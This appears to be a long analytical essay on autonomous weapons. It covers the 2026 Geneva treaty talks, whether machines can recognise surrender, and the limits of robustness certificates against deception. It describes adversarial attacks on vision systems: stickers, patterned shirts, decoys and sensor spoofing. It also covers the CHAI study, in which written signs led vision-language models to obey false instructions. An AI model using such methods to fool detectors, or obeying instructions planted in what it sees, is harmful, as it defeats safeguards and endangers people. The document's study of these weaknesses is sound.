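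CSIS found that a more limited kind of autonomy, in which an operator chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, already raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The ICRC does not count this as an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. CSIS also reports that the recognition software can identify infantry, so for some drones the main obstacle to selecting people may be the rule that an operator has to confirm the target. That rule could change quickly. Главком reports that the Ukrainian authorities and defence companies are discussing whether to relax it, and Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, with no reported deaths so far.

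### The Geneva conference

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was a chance to start negotiating the kind of treaty the ICRC wants. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted the same. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, Anews reports. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference.

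Russia led the resistance. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, the core of the ICRC's proposal, was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but other reports also identify Russia as a main opponent.

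The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules, and The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Israel did too. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, said that the Americans looked for a compromise and that the Russians were deliberately obstructive. The positions of Britain, France and Germany are less clear. Antena 3 lists them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one.

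The result was a mandate for government experts to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. A binding protocol is still possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

Supporters of a treaty could also try the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots had suggested this before the conference. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions left the convention's consensus process and concluded a separate treaty in 2008. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States probably would not join.

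## Whether a machine can recognise surrender

Until states agree on a ban, an army that uses an autonomous weapon against people needs a way to spare those who surrender. To apply Article 41, the rule on surrender, to the person in the doorway, the software would have to perceive four things.

The easiest part of a surrender to detect is the signal itself, such as raised hands, a white cloth or a shouted word. Video can also show a person dropping a rifle in full view. If he left it inside the house, the software can only fail to find a weapon, and it would get the same result if he had a pistol under his coat. Whether he has stopped hostile acts is harder to perceive because no single image can show it, so the software has to follow him from second to second and notice if he reaches for something. It also has to work out what the signal means in its setting, since a man who raises both hands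 may be surrendering, waving to a neighbour or showing a driver how much room there is to reverse.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2015) believed that *Twenty Seconds to Comply* was the first in-depth treatment of the ethics of machines recognising surrender. He assumed that weapons could already tell military from civilian objects in some settings, and asked what difficulty remained. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender, since people can, but he expected it to be hard for perhaps several decades.

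Surrender is hard to recognise partly because the software must perceive what a soldier is doing. To find an enemy soldier, a machine might need only a crude rule, such as a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But that rule would give the same answer whether the soldier is aiming his rifle or has just laid it at his feet. Sparrow also wrote that no vision system could reliably recognise objects in real time while moving through varied surroundings in natural light. This part of his argument is now dated. The Decoder reports CSIS's finding that Ukrainian software identifies infantry as well as tanks, and that the average range of target recognition in combat has grown from 300 metres to a kilometre. Recognising an infantryman at that range is still much easier than seeing whether he has let go of his rifle.

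The rest of the difficulty comes from context. Signals of surrender vary between countries and between types of unit, so Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The person intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent. Sparrow includes the third because surrender works a little like a promise, in that the open declaration changes the person's status.

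He leaves open how reliable a machine would have to be. It might have to do only as well as real soldiers, who sometimes don't bother to check, or as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort. Or it might have to be nearly perfect, on the grounds that a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked at all. People who want to minimise deaths should accept a machine once it does as well as real soldiers, but those who think we owe something to each individual who surrenders will want at least reasonable effort.

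### Ways round the problem

Requiring a person to approve every attack would largely solve the problem, but the weapon would be useless without a radio link and would no longer be autonomous. An army could instead program the weapon to attack only people who are firing. Sparrow expects that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever it came near, and this tactic would be perfectly ethical. An army could also use "non-lethal" weapons, but these sometimes kill, and he argues that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with them either.

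Another idea is a surrender beacon, a radio device that broadcasts an agreed signal. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry one, but Sparrow finds it "wildly implausible" that irregular militias could equip all their members. The weapon would still have to recognise raised hands unless states made the beacon the only valid way to surrender, in which case a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to a machine.

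Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest almost the reverse. Manufacturers would put a radio tag in every hand-held weapon, and autonomous weapons would spare anyone without a tag. They acknowledge that all nations would have to take part and refit their existing weapons. Soldiers would also have a motive to remove the tags, because a tag would help the enemy find them.

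Sparrow thinks the best option is to use autonomous weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew comes on deck. A machine could plausibly learn to recognise both, but surrender by infantry in a city or a jungle is the hardest to recognise.

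### Tight and long leashes

Some weapons will not be able to recognise surrender at all. Sparrow's view of them depends on how long they operate and how much choice of target they have. A heavyweight torpedo can run for up to forty minutes. If the target ship surrenders during that time, he considers its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target at launch. He extends this to autonomous weapons on a "tight leash", which travel quickly or only a short distance and choose among a few targets that their user can already see. These weapons don't need to recognise surrender because the user can check for it before launch.

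An unmanned submarine that hunts all military shipping across a wide area is on a "long leash". Nobody has checked the particular ship it attacks, and the submarine cannot do so itself.

One could still argue that a low enough risk is acceptable. If 2% of the people a weapon encounters have surrendered, and it misses 10% of their signals, it would attack a surrendered person in one encounter out of 500. Sparrow has two objections to this argument. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person whose life is at stake, in which case a low average risk does not fulfil it. Second, the law forbids orders to give no quarter, which might also rule out a weapon that leaves people no real opportunity to surrender, depending on whether armies must safeguard that opportunity or merely not deny it on purpose.

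Sparrow is "conflicted" about weapons on a long leash. He accepts that using them might be ethical if the risk were low enough, but still feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered. His argument for the tight leash is stronger, but it covers only weapons whose user has actually looked for signs of surrender.

### Wood's reply

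Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law is less demanding than critics suppose, because Article 41 depends on what a person "clearly expresses" and not on private intentions. The signals are also conventional. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Wood cites, lists laying down arms and raising the hands, hoisting a white flag, and saying that one surrenders. They generally come with acts that leave the person unable to fight.

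He is right about private intentions, and this removes much of the reason to think the task impossible. The claim about convention is weaker. States disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. Wood says an aircraft can surrender by waggling its wings, but Sparrow says there is no widely agreed way to surrender in air-to-air combat.

"Clearly" also leaves open who or what the signal must be clear to. A white cloth that any soldier would notice may be hard to see on a thermal camera, which registers heat instead of colour. The person in the doorway cannot be expected to know which camera is watching him, and the army chose the camera, so it would have difficulty blaming him.

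### The South Korean sentry

Wood adds that machines can reliably recognise such signals and that some existing weapons already do. But in the footnote, Wood writes only that certain South Korean systems "are claimed" to have this ability, citing a BBC Future article and a 2015 essay.

Velez-Green (2015) writes in one sentence of *The South Korean Sentry* that the SGR-A1, a robotic gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, can give spoken warnings and recognise surrender motions, such as someone dropping a weapon and raising his hands. Velez-Green, then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, was writing about deterrence and gives no test results or error rates. He reports that the robot can spot a target two miles away by day and shoot at up to 800 metres, but he doesn't say how close a person must be for it to recognise a surrender.

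The setting is also unusually easy. Velez-Green says that there are no civilians in the zone and that Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to treat any human there as an enemy. The robot gives a warning first, so a person who raises their hands is probably responding to it. He writes that robotic sensors of the time could not tell combatants from non-combatants. Reports conflict on whether the robot can fire without human approval, and its manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, denied that it can. If the denial is true, a person made the final decision on whether someone was surrendering. The essay is therefore some evidence that engineers built in a surrender-recognition function, but no evidence that the function works reliably.

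### Surrender to robots in Ukraine

In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, and that the Russian soldiers there had surrendered. According to The Decoder, he called it the first such capture of the war and said that Ukrainian forces suffered no casualties.

The report does not specify who or what recognised the surrender. It was very probably people watching video and, if so, the incident is not evidence that software can recognise surrender. CSIS found that soldiers had steered the robots by remote control in a comparable assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, and that people remain in charge of attack decisions in the Ukrainian forces.

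If operators did read the signals from video, the case suggests only that a robot's camera can, at least sometimes, record enough for a person to recognise a surrender. Software might learn to do so from the same video.

### What researchers have tested

The open preprint literature seems to contain no test of surrender recognition that reports data and error rates. Armies and manufacturers may have run such tests without publishing them.

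Researchers have measured how well drones recognise gestures that people use to control them. *UAV-GESTURE* (2019) used 119 outdoor videos of ten people making 13 aircraft- and helicopter-handling signals, and its baseline method was 91.9% accurate. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) reports 96.14% accuracy overall and almost 90% at distances of up to 5 metres. In *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026), a drone hovered in a room in a home while someone made hand gestures. The better of two classifiers correctly identified 85.0% of individual images and 38 of 42 held gestures (90.5%).

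These people wanted the drone to recognise their gestures, knew which gestures it had been trained on and were not under fire. A person who is surrendering has only the first of these advantages. The distances are also far shorter than the 800-metre range of the South Korean gun.

Errors also have different consequences for a weapon. When the drone in the 2025 study misses a gesture, it hovers harmlessly, so its developers worry more about false detections. A weapon that misses a surrender may kill someone, while one that falsely detects a surrender only holds fire. A weapon's developers should therefore accept many more false detections to avoid missing a real surrender. In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026) argues that developers who make the opposite choice should have to document their reasons. Nardacci, who founded a small advocacy group called the Human Flag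 Association, does not claim that anyone has solved surrender recognition. He wants independent auditors to test weapons on surrender scenarios, including faked ones, before armies use them.

A useful test would include people surrendering at various distances and in poor light, as well as soldiers shouldering rifles and civilians waving. It would measure missed surrenders and false detections separately, with enough trials to reveal rare failures.

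### Harder versions of the doorway

A person lying in the doorway could be unconscious, dead, or a sniper in a firing position. The law protects an unconscious person even though he gives no signal, so Wood's argument about clear expression does not apply to him. Wood relies here on what the attacker could reasonably have known, and points out that even a severe wound does not protect someone who keeps fighting. Hinck and colleagues want drones to recognise the wounded from ordinary and thermal video, and note that the software must distinguish them from soldiers lying in ambush, who may be just as still but whom the law does not protect.

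Now suppose he is standing, with his right hand raised and empty, but the door frame hides his left arm. His left hand may be holding a gun, or the arm may be broken. A soldier behind cover could shout at him to step out. Nardacci suggests that software should be able to pause an attack and refer an ambiguous case to a person. In one of his scenarios, a drone's software has no category for surrender, so it classifies a man with raised hands as "still present in threat zone", and the operator approves the strike. A category for possible surrender would help even if recognition were poor, but only with a working radio link and an operator who has time to look. Nardacci warns that fast systems may not leave that time.

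He may also improvise, because he doesn't know what the drone can see or whether it can hear him. He might kneel, wave a towel, point at his rifle and shake his head, or write on a piece of cardboard. Article 41 doesn't list approved gestures. A person watching the video would probably understand all of these gestures, but software that had learned only raised hands and white flags might not recognise any of them. Developers can add each new gesture when they hear of it, but by then the first person who tried it may have been attacked.

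Finally, suppose four people are in the doorway, and one raises his hands while the others keep shooting. Only he is protected. The software has to match the raised hands to the right person and keep track of him as the others move in front of him. *Eye in the Sky* (2018) describes a system that joined points on the body into a skeleton and used the limb angles to identify violent poses in drone images. Its accuracy fell as the number of people in the image rose. Newer software is probably better, but it still cannot see a limb that is behind someone else. The choice of weapon also matters, because a gun could in principle hit the others and spare him, which an exploding drone could not do.

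### Feigned surrender

Sparrow argues that a weapon that cannot detect a feigned surrender would be easy to exploit. Troops could raise their hands whenever it approached and start fighting again once it had left. The law prohibits this as perfidy, but the weapon would still have failed in its mission.

No camera can tell a sincere surrender from a perfect imitation, but under Article 41 the weapon could hold fire until the person commits a hostile act. The software then has to recognise the act, such as a hand moving towards a grenade, and not the intention behind it. The army must be willing to lose the machine, as in Arkin's argument for holding fire.

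This policy is more cautious than the rules for human soldiers. Sparrow notes that soldiers may legitimately attack people who appear to surrender if it is reasonable to conclude that the surrender is a trick. Suppose a unit raised its hands an hour ago, then opened fire, and now raises its hands again. Before attacking, a machine would have to determine with very high confidence that the first surrender was feigned and that this one is too. An army could leave that decision to people. It could also have the machine transmit its video, so that a court could punish the perfidy even if the machine was destroyed.

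Some soldiers who surrender to a drone and later return to the fight will have surrendered sincerely. A drone cannot take prisoners, and if no troops are near enough to do so, Sparrow thinks that the soldiers may rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. He worries that armies would then come to suspect that every surrender to a machine is a trick, which he says would be "disastrous".

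## Whether deliberate deception can be bounded

A soldier who feigns surrender can deceive a human observer as well as a machine. Other tricks work only on software. A patterned shirt may look ordinary to a sentry but keep a neural network from detecting the man wearing it. Engineers can prove that some of these tricks will fail, provided they can state in advance how much a trick may change the image.

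Such a proof, called a robustness certificate, establishes local robustness, which means that no change to one given image within a stated size alters the network's answer. Researchers mainly measure the size of a change by the largest change to any single pixel value or by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With Euclidean distance, many faint changes add up.

In the field, the system receives only an image that an enemy may already have altered. A certificate around that image still helps if the enemy's change was smaller than the certified size, because the network would then have given the unaltered image the same answer. If the change was larger, the certificate may show only that small further changes would leave a wrong answer in place. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes altered images certified to have the same wrong label as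 every image near them.

### Proof by cases

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

To prove robustness, a verification tool searches for a counterexample, an image within the permitted distance that gets a different label. Given enough time, a complete tool will either find one or prove that none exists. Apart from its ReLUs, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. If the tool assumes for each ReLU whether its input is positive or negative, only linear inequalities remain, and standard methods solve these quickly, but n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of assumptions.

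Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every network. They still proved properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each and therefore about 10^90 combinations. Their algorithm splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to, and could ignore many ReLUs altogether. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

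The best current tools combine case-splitting with bound propagation. They start with the range of each pixel value and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value the network computes. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete.

Simple ranges can be much too wide. Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and the network computes x − x. The result is always 0, but a tool that stores only the range of each term will calculate a range of −1 to 1. Better tools therefore track how each value depends on the inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool picks a ReLU and calculates tighter bounds separately for its positive and negative cases.

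### What the tools could prove in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 of the original ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days, and others had never finished. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

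Many of these problems are small, however. Almost a third concern sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values of an image. Two other image classifiers are vision transformers, a newer design that many current systems use, but reduced to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Even on unaltered images, they are right only about 60% of the time.

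Networks are easier to certify if developers train them for it, but this training makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows three of these networks. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

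| Test images | Permitted change per value, in grey levels out of 255 | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

An untrained eye would hardly notice a change of two grey levels. Certifying a network against changes of eight levels, which are still slight, resulted in one that misclassified more than 40% of unaltered photographs.

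Some certificates cover physical movement instead of arbitrary changes to pixels. In one set of 100 problems, the task is to determine whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same answer when the robot's camera moves. Three tools solved 99 of the problems, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree.

The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and made no such errors. Its result supports Omohundro's expectation that AI will make proofs easier to find, although it doesn't extend what a certificate covers.

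### Certificates for object detectors

A classifier only labels an image, but a detector has to find each object and draw a box around it. Researchers usually count a detection as correct if the label is right and the detector's box overlaps the correct box enough. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and often require more than 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width scores exactly 0.5.

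Verification tools have trouble with this division. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, replace it with an equivalent condition. Writing I for the shared area, U for the total area and τ for the required overlap, they check

I − τU > 0

They add layers to the network to calculate this value, so an existing tool can check whether it stays positive for every permitted change to the image.

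They tested small detectors, with five or six layers, on handwritten digits, runways and traffic signs. On 680 digit problems, their method proved robustness in 183 cases, found a counterexample in 240 and left 257 undecided. A method based on ranges proved robustness in 240 cases but cannot find counterexamples. On runways, their method proved 135 cases and the range-based method proved 263. The main advantage of their method was therefore that it finds failures, which helps a developer who can fix them.

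The number of images that could be certified also depended heavily on the required overlap. For traffic signs and a very small permitted change, it fell from all 100 at an overlap of 0.5 to 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7.

Each image contained a single object, and the proofs left out the processing that detectors use to remove false detections. They are far from covering the doorway with four people in it. The 2026 competition included a version of YOLO, a widely used detector, but with a much smaller network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. It also required only that one box keep detecting the object.

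### Adding noise to get a certificate

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run the network on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and take the most common label as the answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, no change to the image smaller than

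R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance can alter the answer. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof considers what an enemy achieves by changing the image by δ. The change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but if δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p before the change, the most vulnerable one has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for this classifier, the label's probability after the change is still

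Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also prove that p and σ alone are not enough to certify a larger distance.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99. Then R is about 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. If an enemy changes all the values equally, each can change by up to

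1.16 / 388 ≈ 0.003

which is about three quarters of one grey level out of 255. Now suppose the enemy changes only 1% of the values, but each by half the full range. The distance is

√(1,505 × 0.5²) ≈ 19.4

or nearly 17 times the certified radius. In fact, no more than five values can change by half the range before the guarantee is lost, and a single colour pixel has three.

More noise or more copies would not close this gap. If 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, we could say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which makes R about 3.8σ. For R to reach 19.4, σ would have to be about 5, or five times the difference between black and white, and that much noise would leave nothing in the picture recognizable.

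Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified for 49% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at a radius of 3. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the first figure to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Even so, an enemy can still exceed a radius of 0.5 by changing two values by half the range.

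The shape of the certified region is also a limitation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary smoothing certifies a ball, which extends equally far in every direction. Other kinds of noise give other shapes. But putting on a different coat changes the image in a way that has little to do with any of these shapes.

### Certificates for patches

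An attacker with a sticker can change a small part of the image by any amount. Patch certificates are designed for this case and assume a limit on the area of the change but not on its strength.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the image with blank masks, positioned so that wherever an attacker places a patch, at least one mask hides it completely. The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, an attacker who then adds a patch cannot change the final answer.

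1. The system tries each mask in turn. At least one of them hides the patch, so at least one answer is correct. If all the answers agree, they are therefore all correct.
2. If they disagree, the system takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask.
3. If the first mask hid the patch, the answer is correct and stays the same whatever the second mask covers. The system accepts it.
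4. If the first mask gave a wrong answer, some second mask hides the patch and the answer changes to the correct one. The system rejects the wrong answer. If it rejects all the minority answers, it keeps the majority one, which is then correct.

The system is the best defense researchers have against stickers. It classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, a small loss of ordinary accuracy. For 62.1% of the photographs, it was correct and certified against a patch covering 2% of the image, anywhere in the frame. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, such a patch measures about 32 by 32 and can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 55, far more than smoothing can certify.

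Masking can certify a classification only if the object remains recognisable when parts of it are hidden. A distant person might be 17 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall in the image, so two 32-by-32-pixel masks, one above the other, would hide him completely. The classifier cannot be expected to find him then, so masking cannot certify that he will be detected. A sharper lens would help, but it would also make any patch he was wearing larger in the image.

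The certificate also assumes a maximum size and number of patches, and an attacker can exceed either. A patterned coat, for example, may cover most of a person. Researchers have extended masking to detectors, where the main worry is a patch that makes the detector miss an object, but the same limits apply.

### Decoys, camouflage, signs and false signals

Deception in the physical world often fits neither kind of certificate.

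- Decoys give the sensor something false to find, such as an inflatable tank. There was never a real tank in the scene, so there is no untouched image from which to measure a change. A detector that reports a tank-shaped object may even be working as intended.
- Camouflage makes a real object harder to distinguish from its surroundings. It usually changes the whole outline of the object, which is more than a small patch and far outside a smoothing radius.
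- Altered signs and markings leave an object recognisable to people but change how software classifies it. A small sticker is the case that patch certificates fit best. Words are a newer problem, because some models read them and may treat them as instructions.
- Sensor spoofing feeds false signals to the sensor itself, such as laser echoes from objects that do not exist or a false satellite-navigation signal. The perception software may process these readings without any error, and a certificate for the camera's network does not cover them. A second type of sensor helps unless the enemy can deceive both.

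Camouflage and decoys are generally lawful ruses of war, unlike a feigned surrender. An army that deploys a machine must therefore expect the enemy to use them routinely.

### What happened in physical tests

Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes the best-known test, which is now old. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a robot's detector on Marines who walked around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

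A human sentry would have noticed Marines giggling under a cardboard box at once, but the detector had apparently been trained mostly on people walking. Eight attempts against one prototype do not measure how well current systems perform. The test still shows that people can deceive a detector without computers or any knowledge of its network, simply by doing something its engineers had not thought of.

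Other researchers designed their deceptions for a particular network. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier misread it as a different sign of their choosing in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. The classifier only had to label the sign and did not have to find it in the street.

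In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested shirts printed with a pattern designed to hide the wearer from YOLOv2, a person detector. The attack succeeded in 74% of cases when they added the pattern to images by computer, but in only 57% when people wore the shirts. Folds, distance and lighting evidently made the attack less reliable. The lower rate is somewhat reassuring, but a soldier who evaded detection more than half the time would still have a considerable advantage.

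Newer systems often use vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image and choose actions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) placed misleading written signs in scenes shown to these models. The signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials with an aerial object-tracking system, 81.8% with a driving system and 68.1% with a drone choosing where to land. Printed signs worked roughly nine times out of ten in tests with a small real vehicle. One of the models tested was GPT-4o, which has since been replaced, so these rates may not hold for current models.

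Unlike the models in the earlier tests, these models read the signs correctly but wrongly obeyed them. A certificate that a model will read a sign the same way after a small change would therefore not have helped. Developers can train a model to ignore written instructions from strangers, but a driving system still has to obey real road signs.

### One failure, used again

An average error rate describes how a detector performs when nobody is choosing scenes to fool it. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 on typical streets. If an enemy finds a disguise that reliably hides people from it, every soldier can wear it, and the detector will miss all of them, even if its miss rate for everyone else is still one in 10,000.

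Let e be the ordinary error rate, q the share of encounters in which people use the trick, and s its success rate. The overall error rate is then

(1 − q)e + qs

If e is 0.01%, q is 10% and s is 57% (the figure for the shirts), the result is about 5.7%, which is 570 times the ordinary rate. Almost all of it comes from the trick, so lowering e further would make no noticeable difference.

Finding the first failure can be quick. Even if an attacker chose disguises at random and only one in 10,000 worked, testing 1,000 a minute in a simulator would turn up a working one in about ten minutes on average. A search that uses the network's internal calculations is usually much faster. In tests by Elboher and colleagues, showing that a detector was not robust for one image took about five milliseconds on average, excluding cases that ran past five minutes.

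These searches assume access to the network. An enemy may get it by capturing a machine. Ukrainian experts who examined Russian drones could already see from the code which targets the software had learned. Without access, the enemy can test disguises on a similar network or watch what the machine misses. A disguise that works on one network sometimes works on another, though less reliably.

Running the same software on many machines makes this worse. If ten machines each had an independent 1% chance of missing a person, the chance that all ten would miss him would be 1 in 10^20. If they share the same network and see him from similar angles, that chance could be close to 1%, and a good disguise could raise it to nearly 100%.

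Developers can make a failure less useful to an enemy by varying the software between machines, combining different sensors and updating networks often. Each measure forces the enemy to search for another one, but none guarantees that the search will fail. A cap on the number of strikes, which the ICRC wants for other reasons, limits the harm if an enemy makes a weapon attack the wrong people, but it doesn't help against an enemy who only wants to stay hidden.

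### Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

Some theorems appear to show that no classifier can avoid this problem. They rely on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, even a small region is close to almost everything else.

Suppose that inputs follow a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, and that a classifier misreads a share e of them. The share of inputs within a distance t of a misread one is then at least

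Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + t)

If the error rate is 1%, at least half of all inputs are within a distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% are within 4.65. These distances are small, since a typical input with 150,528 dimensions is about 388 from the centre. Reducing the error rate to one in a million helps little, because half the inputs are still within 4.75 of an error.

Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, so the theorems rely on assumptions about how images are distributed. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function turns normally distributed numbers into images. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that the images of each class are not packed too densely into a small part of the space of all possible images.

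The mathematics is sound, but the second assumption is doubtful for photographs. Almost every array of pixel values looks like static, so real photographs probably occupy an extremely small part of the space. The density could then be so high that the theorem guarantees nothing, a possibility Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge. The other theorem's assumption of a smooth function is more plausible, since image generators work in roughly that way. But how close the errors are depends on the function.

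Both papers show that many inputs are close to one that the classifier labels differently. Treating this as a problem also assumes that people would give both inputs the same label, which the theorems do not establish. If a small change turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of an 8, the label should change. The theorems hold for every way of dividing the inputs into classes of reasonable size, including the correct one, and would also apply to human vision if its inputs met the same conditions.

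Finally, the nearby errors in these theorems are points in a mathematical space, and an enemy still has to find one and produce it with cloth, paint or light. The physical tests are therefore better evidence of danger than the theorems, but they don't show that the danger is permanent.

Shafahi and colleagues mention another possible defence, letting the classifier answer "don't know". An enemy could then try to provoke that answer. If a weapon holds fire whenever its classifier answers "don't know", it would spare him and any civilian it could not identify. A sticker could stop a car on a motorway if the car is designed to brake on the same answer.

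## Whether a system can tell that it faces something new

A weapon that holds fire when its classifier outputs "don't know" spares people only when the classifier gives that output. A basic classifier cannot give it, because it only calculates a score for each label on a fixed list. It usually converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

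Suppose the labels are "bicycle", "car" and "truck", and someone crosses the road on a mobility scooter. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the probability of "bicycle" is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 94%

If a classifier can choose only between "bicycle", "car" and "truck", the three probabilities it assigns always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". A 94% probability for "bicycle" therefore means only that "bicycle" fits much better than "car" or "truck".

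Developers can add a fourth label, "other", and train the classifier on miscellaneous objects with that label, but this may not work for objects unlike those. They can also reject any image on which the classifier is unsure. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* argues that neither remedy is sufficient, partly because the classifier may be confident about an unknown object.

### Open-set recognition

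Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, restated the task. In the usual "closed set" test, every class of object also appears in the training data. In an open-set test, some classes do not, and "unknown" must be a possible answer. They measure how open a problem is by counting classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If a system trains on ten classes, has to identify all ten and meets no others, openness is zero. If it meets 100 classes in total, openness is 1 − √(20/110), or about 57%. Nobody can count the classes on a street, and Scheirer and colleagues expect openness to approach 100% for almost any unconstrained problem.

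In the paper's main example, a classifier learns to recognise dogs from pictures of dogs, frogs and birds. It treats each picture as a point in a space with many dimensions and places a flat boundary between the dogs and the other animals. Everything on the dogs' side counts as a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training data, so the classifier can easily mistake a raccoon for a dog.

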